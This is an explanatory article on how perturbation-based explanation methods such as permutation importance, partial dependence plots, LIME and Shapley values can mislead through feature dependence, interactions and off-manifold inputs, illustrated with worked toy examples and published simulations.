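# Why perturbation-based explanation methods can mislead: feature dependence, off-manifold inputs and sensitive parameter settings

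## How do perturbation-based explanations work, and what do they take for granted?

Perturbation-based explanation methods test what a machine-learning model relies on by changing its inputs and recording how its output changes. A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes in a set of features (the columns of a table, the words of a text, the regions of an image) and returns a prediction, such as the price of a flat or the probability that a patient has the flu. Many of the most accurate models have too many parts for anyone to see what drives a given prediction. Perturbation methods treat the model as a black box $f$. They only need to send it an input $x$ and read the output $f(x)$, so the same method works on a random forest, a neural network or a company's secret scoring formula. Each deliberate change to one or more features is a perturbation,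 and most of the methods produce an attribution, a score for how much a feature contributed.

Some of these methods describe the model as a whole and others explain one prediction at a time. An auditor checking how far a credit model depends on income across all applicants needs a global explanation, while a rejected applicant who wants to know what counted against her needs a local one. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, also distinguish between effect and importance. Effect methods measure how predictions change when a feature changes, while importance methods mostly measure how much the feature helps the model predict correctly. The two can give completely different results without either being wrong. Molnar and colleagues trained a model on 20 columns of random noise to predict a target that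 was also noise. SHAP, an effect method, picked out the columns the model relied on, while permutation importance on new data rated every column irrelevant, since none of them improved the predictions.

### Three choices behind every method

Most models need a value for every feature, so removing a feature nearly always means replacing its value. A perturbation-based method therefore needs rules for which features to change together, what to replace them with, and how to summarize the outputs in a form people can understand.

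*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) turned this observation into a framework that covers 26 published methods. It divides the choices slightly differently, into how a method removes features, which model behaviour it explains (a single prediction, say, or the error over a whole dataset), and how it summarises each feature's influence. The choice of which features to change together is part of the summary, because a score built from single removals needs different queries from a score built from every possible subset. The three choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues produced more than 60 new methods by recombining them. A weakness in a replacement step will therefore affect every method that uses that step.

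Possible replacements include zeros, a default such as grey pixels, a blurred copy, a value from another row of the data, and the output of a generative model. A few methods avoid choosing a replacement by training a separate model without the feature, but this quickly becomes computationally demanding and, strictly speaking, explains a different model. The table lists the choices for the methods most relevant here. Partial dependence plots and ICE curves are not among the 26, but they can be described well enough using the same questions.

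| Method | Explains | Changed together | Put in their place | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | whole model | one feature, in all rows | that feature's values from other rows | rise in error |
| Partial dependence plot (PDP) | whole model | one feature, in all rows | each value of the feature in turn | average prediction |
| ICE curve | one row | one feature | each value of the feature in turn | the prediction, as a curve |
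| Occlusion | one prediction | one feature or image patch | a fixed baseline | drop in output |
| LIME | one prediction | random subsets | a baseline or random draws | coefficients of a weighted fit |
| Shapley value | one prediction | every subset, or a sample of them | usually draws from real rows | average contribution |

### Shuffling a column and sweeping a column

In this toy example, a model prices five flats in thousands of euros from two features, floor area and number of rooms, using the rule $f = 3 \times \text{area} + 20 \times \text{rooms}$. The last two columns show the effect of shuffling the room counts.

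| Flat | Floor area (m²) | Rooms | Predicted price | Rooms after shuffle | m² per room after shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | 110 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 50 | 2 | 190 | 4 | 12.5 |
| C | 70 | 3 | 270 | 1 | 70 |
| D | 100 | 4 | 380 | 2 | 50 |
| E | 140 | 6 | 540 | 3 | 46.7 |

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when one feature's column is shuffled. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which are averages of many decision trees. In the averaged form that Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, use, the importance of feature $j$ is

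$$VI_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

where $y_i$ is the true outcome for row $i$, $L$ is the loss (a measure of error), and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is row $i$ with its value of feature $j$ swapped for one from the shuffled column. The intuition is that if the model needs a feature, scrambling it should hurt. Suppose that the five flats sold for exactly the predicted prices, so that the error starts at zero. After the shuffle flat A has five rooms too many and its prediction is off by 100, and the other four are off by 40, 40, 40 and 60. The mean absolute error rises from 0 to 56, which is the importance of the room count for this particular shuffle. The same reordering applied to floor area gives 192.

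Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the two errors instead of subtracting them, so a value of 2 means that the loss doubles and a value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature. They also say that the shuffle must make the feature useless for predicting the outcome while leaving the overall spread of its values unchanged.

A partial dependence plot does without the true outcomes. It sets the feature to one value $v$ in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for the next value:

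$$PD_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i^{v,j})$$

Here $x_i^{v,j}$ is row $i$ with feature $j$ set to $v$. The average predicted price is 254 when each of the five flats has one room and 354 when each has six. The line rises by 20 per room, which is the coefficient in the formula. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that the slope always equals the coefficient for a linear model fitted by least squares, however strongly its features depend on each other.

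An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve is the same calculation for one row, without the average: $ICE_{i,j}(v) = f(x_i^{v,j})$. Flat A's curve runs from 110 at one room to 210 at six, and flat E's from 440 to 540. The partial dependence plot (PDP) is the average of the ICE curves. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed ICE curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* because an average can hide opposite trends. If extra rooms raised the price in one district and lowered it in another, the PDP might be flat even though the individual curves rose or fell. "Conditional" here means only that the row's other features stay at their observed values, and does not refer to the conditional distribution.

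### Marginal and conditional distributions

The shuffle drew its new room counts from the feature's marginal distribution, which describes how room counts vary in the data regardless of floor area. In the table, each of the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 has a probability of one fifth. The conditional distribution, $P(\text{rooms} \mid \text{area})$, describes how room counts vary among flats of a given size. In the table, a 30 m² flat always has one room. In a larger dataset, flats of that size would probably mostly have one room, occasionally two, and never six. If the features were independent, the two distributions would be the same, and it wouldn't matter which one the replacement came from. Here the correlation between area and rooms is above 0.99, so the distributions differ about as much as they can.

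The last column of the table shows how the shuffle changes individual rows. Flat C becomes a 70 m² loft with a single room, which is unusual but easy to imagine. Flat B has four rooms in 50 m² and must be cramped. Flat A has six rooms averaging 5 m² each, and less once the kitchen is subtracted. A partial dependence plot goes further than a single shuffle because it combines every room count with every floor area. With five of each, that makes 25 flats, 20 of which do not occur in the data. In other datasets, the same procedure produces impossible cases. Borgonovo and colleagues mention children who are retired, and Hooker and Mentch note that testing the pregnancy-status feature in a model that also includes gender would query pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

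On a chart of size against number of rooms, the five real flats lie close to a line from small flats with few rooms to large flats with many, and most of the chart is empty. The populated part is called the data manifold, and an off-manifold input is one in a region where real data are absent or very rare. An input can be missing from the table without being off-manifold. The one-room loft may be missing only because five rows are a small sample, whereas the 30 m² flat with six rooms would be missing even from a million rows. Inputs can also end up off the manifold without feature dependence. Molnar and colleagues point out that some tools vary a feature along an evenly spaced grid, so if the feature has a few extreme values, many grid points fall in the gap between those values and the rest of the data.

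A model's output for an input far from its training data is an extrapolation. Suppose we also model the flats with two decision trees, which sort inputs into groups and predict the average price of the training examples in each group. One tree uses only floor area and the other only the number of rooms, and each puts every flat in its own group. Both reproduce all five prices in the table exactly, as the linear formula does. But for the made-up flat with 30 m² and six rooms, the formula gives 210, the floor-area tree gives 110 (the price of flat A), and the rooms tree gives 540 (the price of flat E). We can't tell from the five real flats which prediction is right, and there may be no right answer. As Hooker and Mentch note, predictions in such a region depend mostly on how the particular learning method happens to extrapolate.

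Drawing replacements from the conditional distribution would keep the altered rows realistic. But it requires estimating how each feature is distributed given every combination of the others, which Covert and colleagues describe as computationally challenging in practice. Replacements from the marginal distribution can be drawn directly from a copy of the data, without any estimation, which largely explains why this approach is popular.

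### Explaining a single prediction

Occlusion is the most direct of the local methods. It replaces one feature with a fixed baseline and reports how far the output drops:

$$a_j = f(x) - f(x_{-j}, b_j)$$

where $x_{-j}$ stands for all the other features at their actual values and $b_j$ is the baseline, often zero. Covert and colleagues trace the method to Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 work on image networks, and in an image the "feature" is a patch of pixels. The intuition is that covering up what the model was looking at should change its answer. For flat E, setting the room count to zero lowers the price from 540 to 420, so rooms get an attribution of 120, and setting the floor area to zero gives area 420. The cost is one query per feature, plus one for the original.

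LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The idea is that a complicated model may look roughly like a straight line if one stays close enough to a single input. LIME fits that line and reports it. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, break the procedure into four steps:

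1. Perturb. LIME makes many altered copies of the input. In a text it deletes random words, and in an image it greys out random super-pixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. In a table it divides each feature into ranges called bins and draws new values at random, one feature at a time. Each copy gets a code $z'$ of ones and zeros that records which parts are still "as in the original".
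2. Query. The black box returns a prediction $f(z)$ for every altered copy $z$.
3. Weight. Copies close to the original count for more. In the 2016 paper the weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, the setting that fixes how fast the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit. LIME looks for the simple model $g$, the surrogate, that best reproduces the black box's answers on the weighted copies.

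As a formula, LIME minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity, for example a cap on the number of words that the explanation may mention. The surrogate's coefficients are the attributions. They can only ever speak of the parts that the method switches on and off. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, where no list of present and absent patches could explain the label, because the colour runs through all of them.

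Shapley values take a different route from single removals to a score per feature. Removing one feature at a time goes wrong when two features do the same job, since either can go without any change in the output. Trying them in only one order is arbitrary, because whichever comes first collects the credit. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had solved the same problem for games in which players share a joint payoff: average each player's contribution over all the orders in which the players could have joined. With features as players this becomes

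$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $S$ is a subset that does not contain $j$. The fraction looks forbidding but is just the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. The term in brackets is what $j$ adds when it joins them.

The explanation then depends on the value function $v$, which gives the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Unlike a game, which has a payoff for every group of players, a pricing model has no price for a flat of unknown size, so somebody has to define one. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), defines $v$ as a conditional expectation, $v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, where $x_S$ stands for the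 values of the known features. To make the calculation feasible, the paper then assumes that the features are independent, which gives the marginal version, $v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$. This version keeps the known features, fills in the unknown ones $\bar S$ from real rows, and averages the model's outputs.

For flat E, with the five flats as background data, the marginal version of $v$ is 298 when neither feature is known, which is the average prediction. It is 484 when only the floor area is known, 354 when only the room count is known, and 540, the actual prediction, when both are known. If area comes first, it adds 186 and rooms then add 56. The reverse order gives each feature the same amount, so the Shapley values are 186 for area and 56 for rooms. They sum to 242, the difference between flat E's prediction and the average. Shapley values always add up in this way, and a feature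 that never changes $v$ always gets zero. These are two of the properties that single out the Shapley value.

The figure of 354 appeared earlier as the height of the partial dependence plot at six rooms. The two match because SHAP's averaging is the same operation as a partial dependence plot's, as Borgonovo and colleagues observe, following earlier work by Mase and others. SHAP therefore averages over the same improbable flats. The conditional version would average over only real ones, but it would credit area and rooms with 121 each, and researchers disagree about which split is right. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

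Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every subset of features, which for 30 features means more than a billion, so software usually samples subsets or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model. Kernel SHAP, a popular shortcut, uses LIME's regression. Lundberg and Lee proved that this regression returns Shapley values if it has no complexity penalty and uses a particular set of weights. Those weights favour subsets with almost all or almost none of the features, whereas LIME's own weights favour copies close to the original.

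### What the methods assume

All of these methods rest on the assumption that features can vary separately. In the formula $3 \times \text{area} + 20 \times \text{rooms}$, changing the room count while holding the floor area fixed cleanly isolates the effect of the room term, but it would be an unusual change to a real flat. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know which terms the formula contains. It is a problem for someone who wants to learn how much buyers value an extra room, because in the data extra rooms have always come with more floor area.

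These methods also assume that the model's predictions on altered inputs are meaningful. People normally trust a model because it has low error on held-out data, which consists of real rows from the same source as the training set. That low error doesn't guarantee sensible predictions for a 30 m² flat with six rooms, or for a photograph with a grey square in the middle. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Molnar and colleagues accept that extrapolation can be the correct choice for studying a model's sensitivity outside the data distribution. For instance, an engineer who worries about mistyped room counts wants to know what the model does with impossible flats. But most people who ask for an explanation of a prediction have a different purpose, and a score that averages real and impossible flats with equal weight is hard for them to interpret.

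Finally, a user who takes an attribution at face value assumes that the method's settings did not determine it. Hooker and Mentch list the lack of tuning parameters as an advantage of permutation importance and partial dependence plots. The local methods do have settings, such as the kernel width, bins and number of samples in LIME, the background data in SHAP, and the baseline in occlusion. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions, and want studies to report them alongside the scores. That would help because, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), the explanations themselves provide no means of checking whether their assumptions hold. For example, occlusion with a baseline of zero attributes 120 to Flat E's six rooms. With the average room count of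 3.2 as the baseline, the same method on the same model attributes 56 to them, and a user who sees only one of these figures cannot tell from it that another baseline would give a different one.

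## What is missed when inputs are changed one at a time?

The flat-price formula, 3 × area + 20 × rooms, is an easy case because an extra room adds 20 whatever the floor area. Most black-box models contain interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A method that changes one feature at a time can miss large effects in these models. Dependence between features makes this worse, but the failures below occur without it. The features in every example here are independent, so the altered inputs are all realistic.

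### Redundant features

Suppose an alarm has two sensors and goes off if either reads 1. Its output is $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$, which is 1 at the input (1, 1). Occlusion with a baseline of 0 switches off the first sensor, but the alarm still sounds, so that sensor's score is $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 0$. The second sensor also gets 0, and the explanation accounts for none of the output. Shapley values average each sensor's contribution over the two orders in which the sensors can be switched on. Whichever sensor comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5.

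Adding one sensor at a time to the baseline doesn't help, because each sensor then gets a score of 1 and the scores add up to twice the output. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021), which applies these methods to investment returns, has a two-feature example where leaving out one feature at a time also gives both a score of zero.

Large neural networks often contain this kind of backup. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) notes that language models in the BERT family can lose some of their internal representations of words without much harm, but this doesn't show that those representations are unimportant. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the same problem in teams of language-model agents. When every agent has a clone that can do its work, removing any one agent changes nothing,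 so all the scores fall to zero.

Some methods highlight only one of the two features. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested this on images with two patches, either of which was enough for the model's full output. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small part of the image that preserves the output, tended to highlight only one patch. Most of the other methods highlighted both, but some of these also highlighted patches with no influence, so their results may be weak evidence that they can identify the patches that affect the output.

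A score of zero still correctly shows that the alarm could do without that one sensor, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the two zeros that both sensors can be removed. *MinShap* (2026) treats whether a feature can be dropped as a question of feature selection, separate from attribution, and points out that a redundant feature can have a positive Shapley value.

If the alarm instead needs both sensors, so that $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, occlusion gives each sensor 1, but the Shapley values are again 0.5 each. So a user who sees only the Shapley values can't tell whether a sensor is a backup or is indispensable.

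### Averages that cancel

Now let the two features be fair coins, coded 0 and 1, and let the model compute XOR, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Whether the first coin is 0 or 1, the output depends on the second coin and averages 0.5. The same holds with the coins swapped, so both partial dependence plots are flat at 0.5, although the two coins together determine the output.

The partial dependence of $x_1$ is also flat for $f = x_1 x_2$ if both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Its value at $x_1 = v$ is $v$ times the mean of $x_2$, which is zero. But the ICE curve of a row with $x_2 = 0.8$ rises from −0.8 to 0.8 as $x_1$ goes from −1 to 1, and the curve of a row with $x_2 = -0.8$ falls from 0.8 to −0.8. The ICE curves show that $x_1$ matters, but not which other feature reverses the slope. With many features, finding it takes a further search, for example by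 colouring the curves by each candidate in turn.

In both examples, the method queried the informative inputs. For the coins, the partial dependence plot uses all four combinations, but averaging them hides the pattern. Permutation importance uses similar queries but compares each prediction with the true outcome before averaging, so opposite errors can't cancel. Shuffling either coin makes about half of the predictions wrong, so the error rises from 0 to 0.5.

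If averaging is the problem, one remedy is to average over smaller groups. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026) describes GADGET, a method that looks for the split of the data that most reduces the variation among individual effects, then draws a separate plot for each subgroup. In the product example, a split at $x_2 = 0$ gives one plot with a slope of 0.5 and another with a slope of −0.5. Some variation remains, since the individual slopes in the upper group still run from 0 to 1. In the coin example, a single split removes all the variation. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) extends the use of subgroups to feature dependence, which it names, together with interactions, as the main reason explanation methods disagree.

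### How much of the input space do the tests reach?

Occlusion has a more basic problem than averaging. It starts from a single input and never queries most combinations. Statisticians know this problem from sensitivity analysis, which studies how much each uncertain input contributes to the uncertainty in a model's output. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) makes a geometric argument against one-at-a-time designs.

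Rescale every input to run from 0 to 1, so that the possible inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1, and start at the centre. Moving one input by at most ½ leads to a point at most ½ away from the centre. All the test points therefore lie inside the ball that just touches the cube's faces. The corners, where every input is extreme, are $\sqrt{d}/2$ away for $d$ inputs, which is 0.87 in three dimensions and 1.58 in ten. The ball fills this share of the cube:

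$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{2^d\,\Gamma(d/2+1)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the function that extends factorials to fractions. The share is 79% for two inputs, 52% for three and 0.25% for ten.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues add in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019) that even the ball overstates how much of the input space is explored, since the points lie only on a cross of $d$ lines through the centre. They reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas and found that 42% did not explore the input space properly. Saltelli gives an example in *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016) of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for a particular combination of inputs, which a one-at-a-time analysis would never find.

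The other 99.75% of the cube is the space in which the model could behave unexpectedly, not the share of its behaviour that goes unseen. How much unexpected behaviour there is depends on the interactions between inputs. If the model is additive, meaning that it is a sum of separate functions of each input, then sweeping each input over its full range reveals the whole model, even if those functions are curved. Volume also can't show how much a set of test points reveals, because any finite set has a volume of zero, even a well-spread one.

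Occlusion tests only a small share of the possible inputs. With ten features that are either present or replaced by a baseline, there are 1,024 possible inputs, and occlusion queries 11 of them, or about 1%. This criticism applies less to permutation importance and partial dependence plots. They also change one feature at a time, but they do so from every row in the data, and Saltelli and colleagues count designs repeated from many starting points as global.

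### Does changing features jointly solve the problem?

LIME and Shapley values switch features off in groups, so they do reach the corners. But Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that this introduces a different error, even with independent features and exact calculations. Their example is a model with two formulas and a switch:

$$f = \begin{cases} a_1X_1 + a_2X_2 & \text{if } X_6 < 0 \\ a_3X_3 + a_4X_4 & \text{if } X_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

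For an input with a negative $X_6$, the model uses only $X_1$ and $X_2$, and no change to $X_3$ alone can affect the prediction. $X_3$ still gets a Shapley value, for the following reason. Write $p$ for the probability that $X_6$ is positive. If $X_6$ is already known when $X_3$ joins, the second formula is off and $X_3$ adds nothing. If $X_6$ is not yet known, the calculation fills it in at random, and the second formula applies with probability $p$. Learning $X_3$ then shifts the expected output by $p\,a_3(x_3 - E[X_3])$. $X_3$ comes before $X_6$ in half of all orders, so

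$$\phi_3 = \frac{p}{2}\,a_3\,(x_3 - E[X_3])$$

By the same reasoning, $X_1$ gets only $1 - p/2$ of its effect in the formula that applies. The table shows one input, with all coefficients equal to 1 and all features spread evenly between −1 and 1, so $p$ is ½. The prediction for this input is 0.3, and the average prediction is 0.

| Feature | Value | Contribution in the active formula | Shapley value |
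|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| $X_2$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| $X_3$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0.225 |
| $X_4$ | −0.1 | 0 | −0.025 |
| $X_6$ | −0.5 | (switch) | −0.125 |

$X_3$ gets the highest score, although the model didn't use it for this prediction. Occlusion, which did badly on the alarm, correctly gives it a score of zero.

Amoukou and Brunel's theorem covers any model that divides the input space into boxes and applies a separate linear formula in each. It states that, with independent features, a Shapley value is a sum of terms from all the boxes, including those that the input isn't in. For a feature $l$ that doesn't help to set the boundaries of any box, the result simplifies to

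$$\phi_l = (x_l - E[X_l])\sum_k W_k\,a_{l,k}$$

where $a_{l,k}$ is the feature's coefficient in box $k$. The weight $W_k$ is the chance of landing in box $k$ when some features are known and the rest are random, averaged over all the sets of features that could be known. The weights add up to 1, so the Shapley value uses a blend of the feature's coefficients across the whole model. In the example, the box that contains the input has a weight of 0.75. If ten features set its boundaries, each with a fifty-fifty chance of falling on the right side, the weight drops to 0.18.

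Amoukou and Brunel conclude that Shapley values can give importance to features that are irrelevant both locally and globally. "Globally irrelevant" here means only that the feature sets no boundaries. $X_3$ still matters a great deal to the model whenever $X_6$ is positive. The formula gives a Shapley value of exactly zero to any feature that has a coefficient of zero in every box and plays no part in the boundaries.

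They also claim that LIME fails in the same way, but haven't yet proved it. This is plausible because some of LIME's altered copies cross over to a positive $X_6$, where $X_3$ affects the output, and the surrogate fits one line to both sides. If LIME samples and weights each feature separately and fits the line to the raw values, the coefficient of $X_3$ is $a_3$ times the weighted share of copies that crossed over. A narrower kernel would reduce that share, although halving the kernel width changed LIME's coefficients considerably in the same paper. The supporting simulation is less convincing. It sets $a_1$ and $a_3$ to zero, so neither $X_1$ nor $X_3$ appears in either formula, and the non-zero coefficients LIME gave them are probably sampling noise.

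Whether the Shapley value of $X_3$ is a mistake depends on what the user wants to know. Molnar and colleagues argue that users should judge an interpretation method against a stated goal. A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over coalitions, the sets of features that might already be known. Someone who knows only that $X_3$ is 0.9 should expect a prediction of 0.45, but should remove that 0.45 on learning that $X_6$ is negative. The Shapley values split this reversal between the two features, and the total still comes to 0.3. This is a reasonable account of how the prediction differs from the average, but a poor guide for an applicant who wants to know what to change, because changing $X_3$ would leave the prediction at 0.3.

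*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) takes the stricter view. It calls a feature irrelevant if no irreducible set of features that explains the prediction includes it, and considers it misleading to rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. In the table, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_6$ together fix the prediction at 0.3, and every set that fixes it includes all three. $X_3$ is therefore irrelevant, and its score is misleading by this standard.

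### Scoring pairs and scoring regions

An interaction index keeps the averaging over coalitions but gives pairs of features a score of their own. For features $i$ and $j$ it averages the following quantity over the sets $S$ of other features:

$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

The index measures what the two features add together beyond what they add separately. It is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the alarm with a backup sensor and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the alarm that needs both sensors. The index therefore separates the two cases, which had identical Shapley values. For $X_3$ and $X_6$ it is −0.45, which cancels the 0.45 that $X_3$ adds on its own.

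Scoring pairs and larger groups of features takes much more computation. Ten features have 45 pairs, and thirty have 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. An exact score for each pair again requires every subset of the remaining features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used sampling to avoid the exponential computation required for exact single-feature scores. Sampling can also be used for pairs, but there are many more scores to estimate and read.

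Amoukou and Brunel's proposal, R-LOCO, explains regions instead. It builds on LOCO (leave out covariates), which measures how much worse a model's predictions become without a given feature. R-LOCO calculates this loss for every row and feature, groups rows with similar losses, and explains a new input by the average losses in the nearest group. If a group lies entirely inside one box, the scores of features that set no boundaries depend only on the formula in that box. If some rows are in the wrong group, the error grows in proportion to their share.

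On the switch model with all coefficients equal to 1, the two features that the active formula uses should take the top two places. R-LOCO filled 97% of these places correctly, LIME 53% and Shapley values 41%. The theorem's weights of 0.75 and 0.25 imply that exact Shapley values should fill about 80% correctly when the switch is left out of the ranking, as it was here. The leak from the unused formula therefore can't explain a result as low as 41%. On a harder model with interactions inside the regions, R-LOCO's figure fell to 67%, while LIME and Shapley values both scored 44%.

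R-LOCO also depends on finding the regions. Amoukou and Brunel give the counterexample of a model that outputs $X_2$ when $X_1$ is positive and $-X_2$ when $X_1$ is negative. The squared losses are the same in both regions, so the grouping can't separate them. To fix this, they suggest adding the signed changes in the prediction.

Redundancy also remains a problem, because LOCO leaves out one feature at a time. In the example of the alarm with a backup sensor, suppose each sensor reads 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both read 1, a model without one sensor still predicts 1 from the other. Omitting either sensor therefore causes no loss, so in a group of such rows R-LOCO gives both sensors a score of zero, as occlusion does.

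## Why do dependent features distort permutation importance and effect plots?

If two features each follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.9, the difference $x_1 - x_2$ has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. Its standard deviation is therefore 0.45, and 95% of real rows have a difference between −0.88 and 0.88. Shuffling one column removes the correlation and raises the standard deviation of the difference to 1.41, so about 54% of shuffled rows fall outside that range.

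Real rows are even rarer in the far corners. Fewer than one in 10,000 combines a value from the lowest fifth of $x_1$ with one from the highest fifth of $x_2$, so a dataset of 2,000 rows probably contains none. After a shuffle, one row in 25 has this combination, or about 80 rows. How much these rows distort an explanation depends on what the model predicts for them.

### A simulation with a known ranking

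Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, expanded the earlier paper by Hooker and Mentch, and the journal *Statistics and Computing* published the result in 2021. They generated data from a formula, so that they knew how the ten features should rank:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0\,x_6 + 0.5\,x_7 + 0.8\,x_8 + 1.2\,x_9 + 1.5\,x_{10} + \varepsilon$$

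Each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The features are independent except for $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are correlated through a Gaussian copula. The copula draws two correlated normal values and converts each to its percentile, so each feature on its own stays uniform. Since $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ have the same coefficient as the correlated pair, all five should be equally important.

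Hooker and colleagues trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model on 2,000 rows, ranked the features by permutation importance, and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations. When the correlation was 0, the order was correct for all three models, including the five-way tie. When it was 0.9, $x_1$ and $x_2$ ranked above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ in the forest and the network, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger coefficient. The ranking for the linear model didn't change.

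Their Theorem 1 explains why the linear model is immune. For a linear model fitted by least squares, with squared error as the loss, the average permutation importance over all shuffles is

$$E[VI_j] = 2\,\hat\beta_j^2\,s_j^2$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is the fitted coefficient and $s_j^2$ is the variance of the feature in the data. The formula contains no correlation term. A shuffled value and the original value have the same variance and no connection to each other, so their squared difference averages $2s_j^2$, and the model multiplies it by $\hat\beta_j^2$ wherever the row happens to lie. Hooker and colleagues conclude that a large bias requires both correlated features and a flexible learning method, though they add that this combination is very common in practice.

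More data removes the distortion only when the correlation is weak. In a second experiment, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, which should give them an average rank of 4, where 1 is the least important. They varied the correlation and the number of rows, from 100 to 5,000. Even a weak correlation raised the pair's rank in small datasets, but this effect disappeared in larger ones, presumably because real rows had filled the gaps. With strong correlations, the rank fell as the dataset grew, but never below 5.

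### How forests and networks extrapolate

Hooker and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with a simpler case of two features, again with a copula correlation of 0.9. Here $y = x_1 + \varepsilon$ and $x_2$ has no effect, so a correct model's predictions would not depend on $x_2$ anywhere. The forests they trained on 200 rows came close to this near the data, but in the two empty corners their predictions also changed with $x_2$.

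This happens because each split in a random forest can usually choose from only a random selection of the features, so some splits have to use $x_2$ as a stand-in for $x_1$, which works well on real rows. Suppose that shuffling moves a row from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). The right prediction is still 0.1, but no training row lies near the new point, so the leaf (the final group) that covers it must stretch across empty space to reach some data. In some trees, the leaf extends up from the bottom-left corner and the prediction is about 0.1. In others, it extends left from the top-right corner, where $y$ is about 0.9. If a quarter of the trees are of this second type, the forest predicts 0.3. The error of 0.2 is four times the standard deviation of the noise, and it raises the permutation importance of $x_2$.

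This doesn't explain why both features gain importance when both have the same effect, as in the ten-feature simulation. Hooker and colleagues attribute this to correlation strengthening the signal that the pair shares, which makes the forest split on them more often. When $x_1$ rises by 1, $x_2$ rises by about 0.9 on average, so an outcome that contains $x_1 + x_2$ rises by 1.9. A tree that splits on $x_1$ therefore learns a step nearly twice as large as the coefficient warrants. If the outcome contained $x_1 - x_2$ instead, it would rise by only 0.1, and splitting on either feature would barely improve the tree's fit. This is consistent with earlier work, cited in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025), which found that tree-based methods understate correlated features when the coefficients and the correlation have opposite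 signs.

With neural networks, the problem is unstable predictions. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on data from the same two-feature formula and found that the networks' predictions differed much more from one another in the empty corners than near the data. They suspect a cause similar to the one that makes high-degree polynomials swing wildly outside the range of the data, but didn't test this. Squared error penalises deviations in both directions, so erratic predictions raise the importance score even if they are right on average.

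The evidence is weaker for networks than for forests. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation with the same formula, sample size and correlation. The forest's scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ again rose, but the network's scores stayed close to their values for independent features. Like the linear model, their networks explained about 99% of the variance on new data, so the networks had probably learned something close to the true straight-line formula and extrapolated it correctly. How badly a network extrapolates into the corners may therefore depend a good deal on its training.

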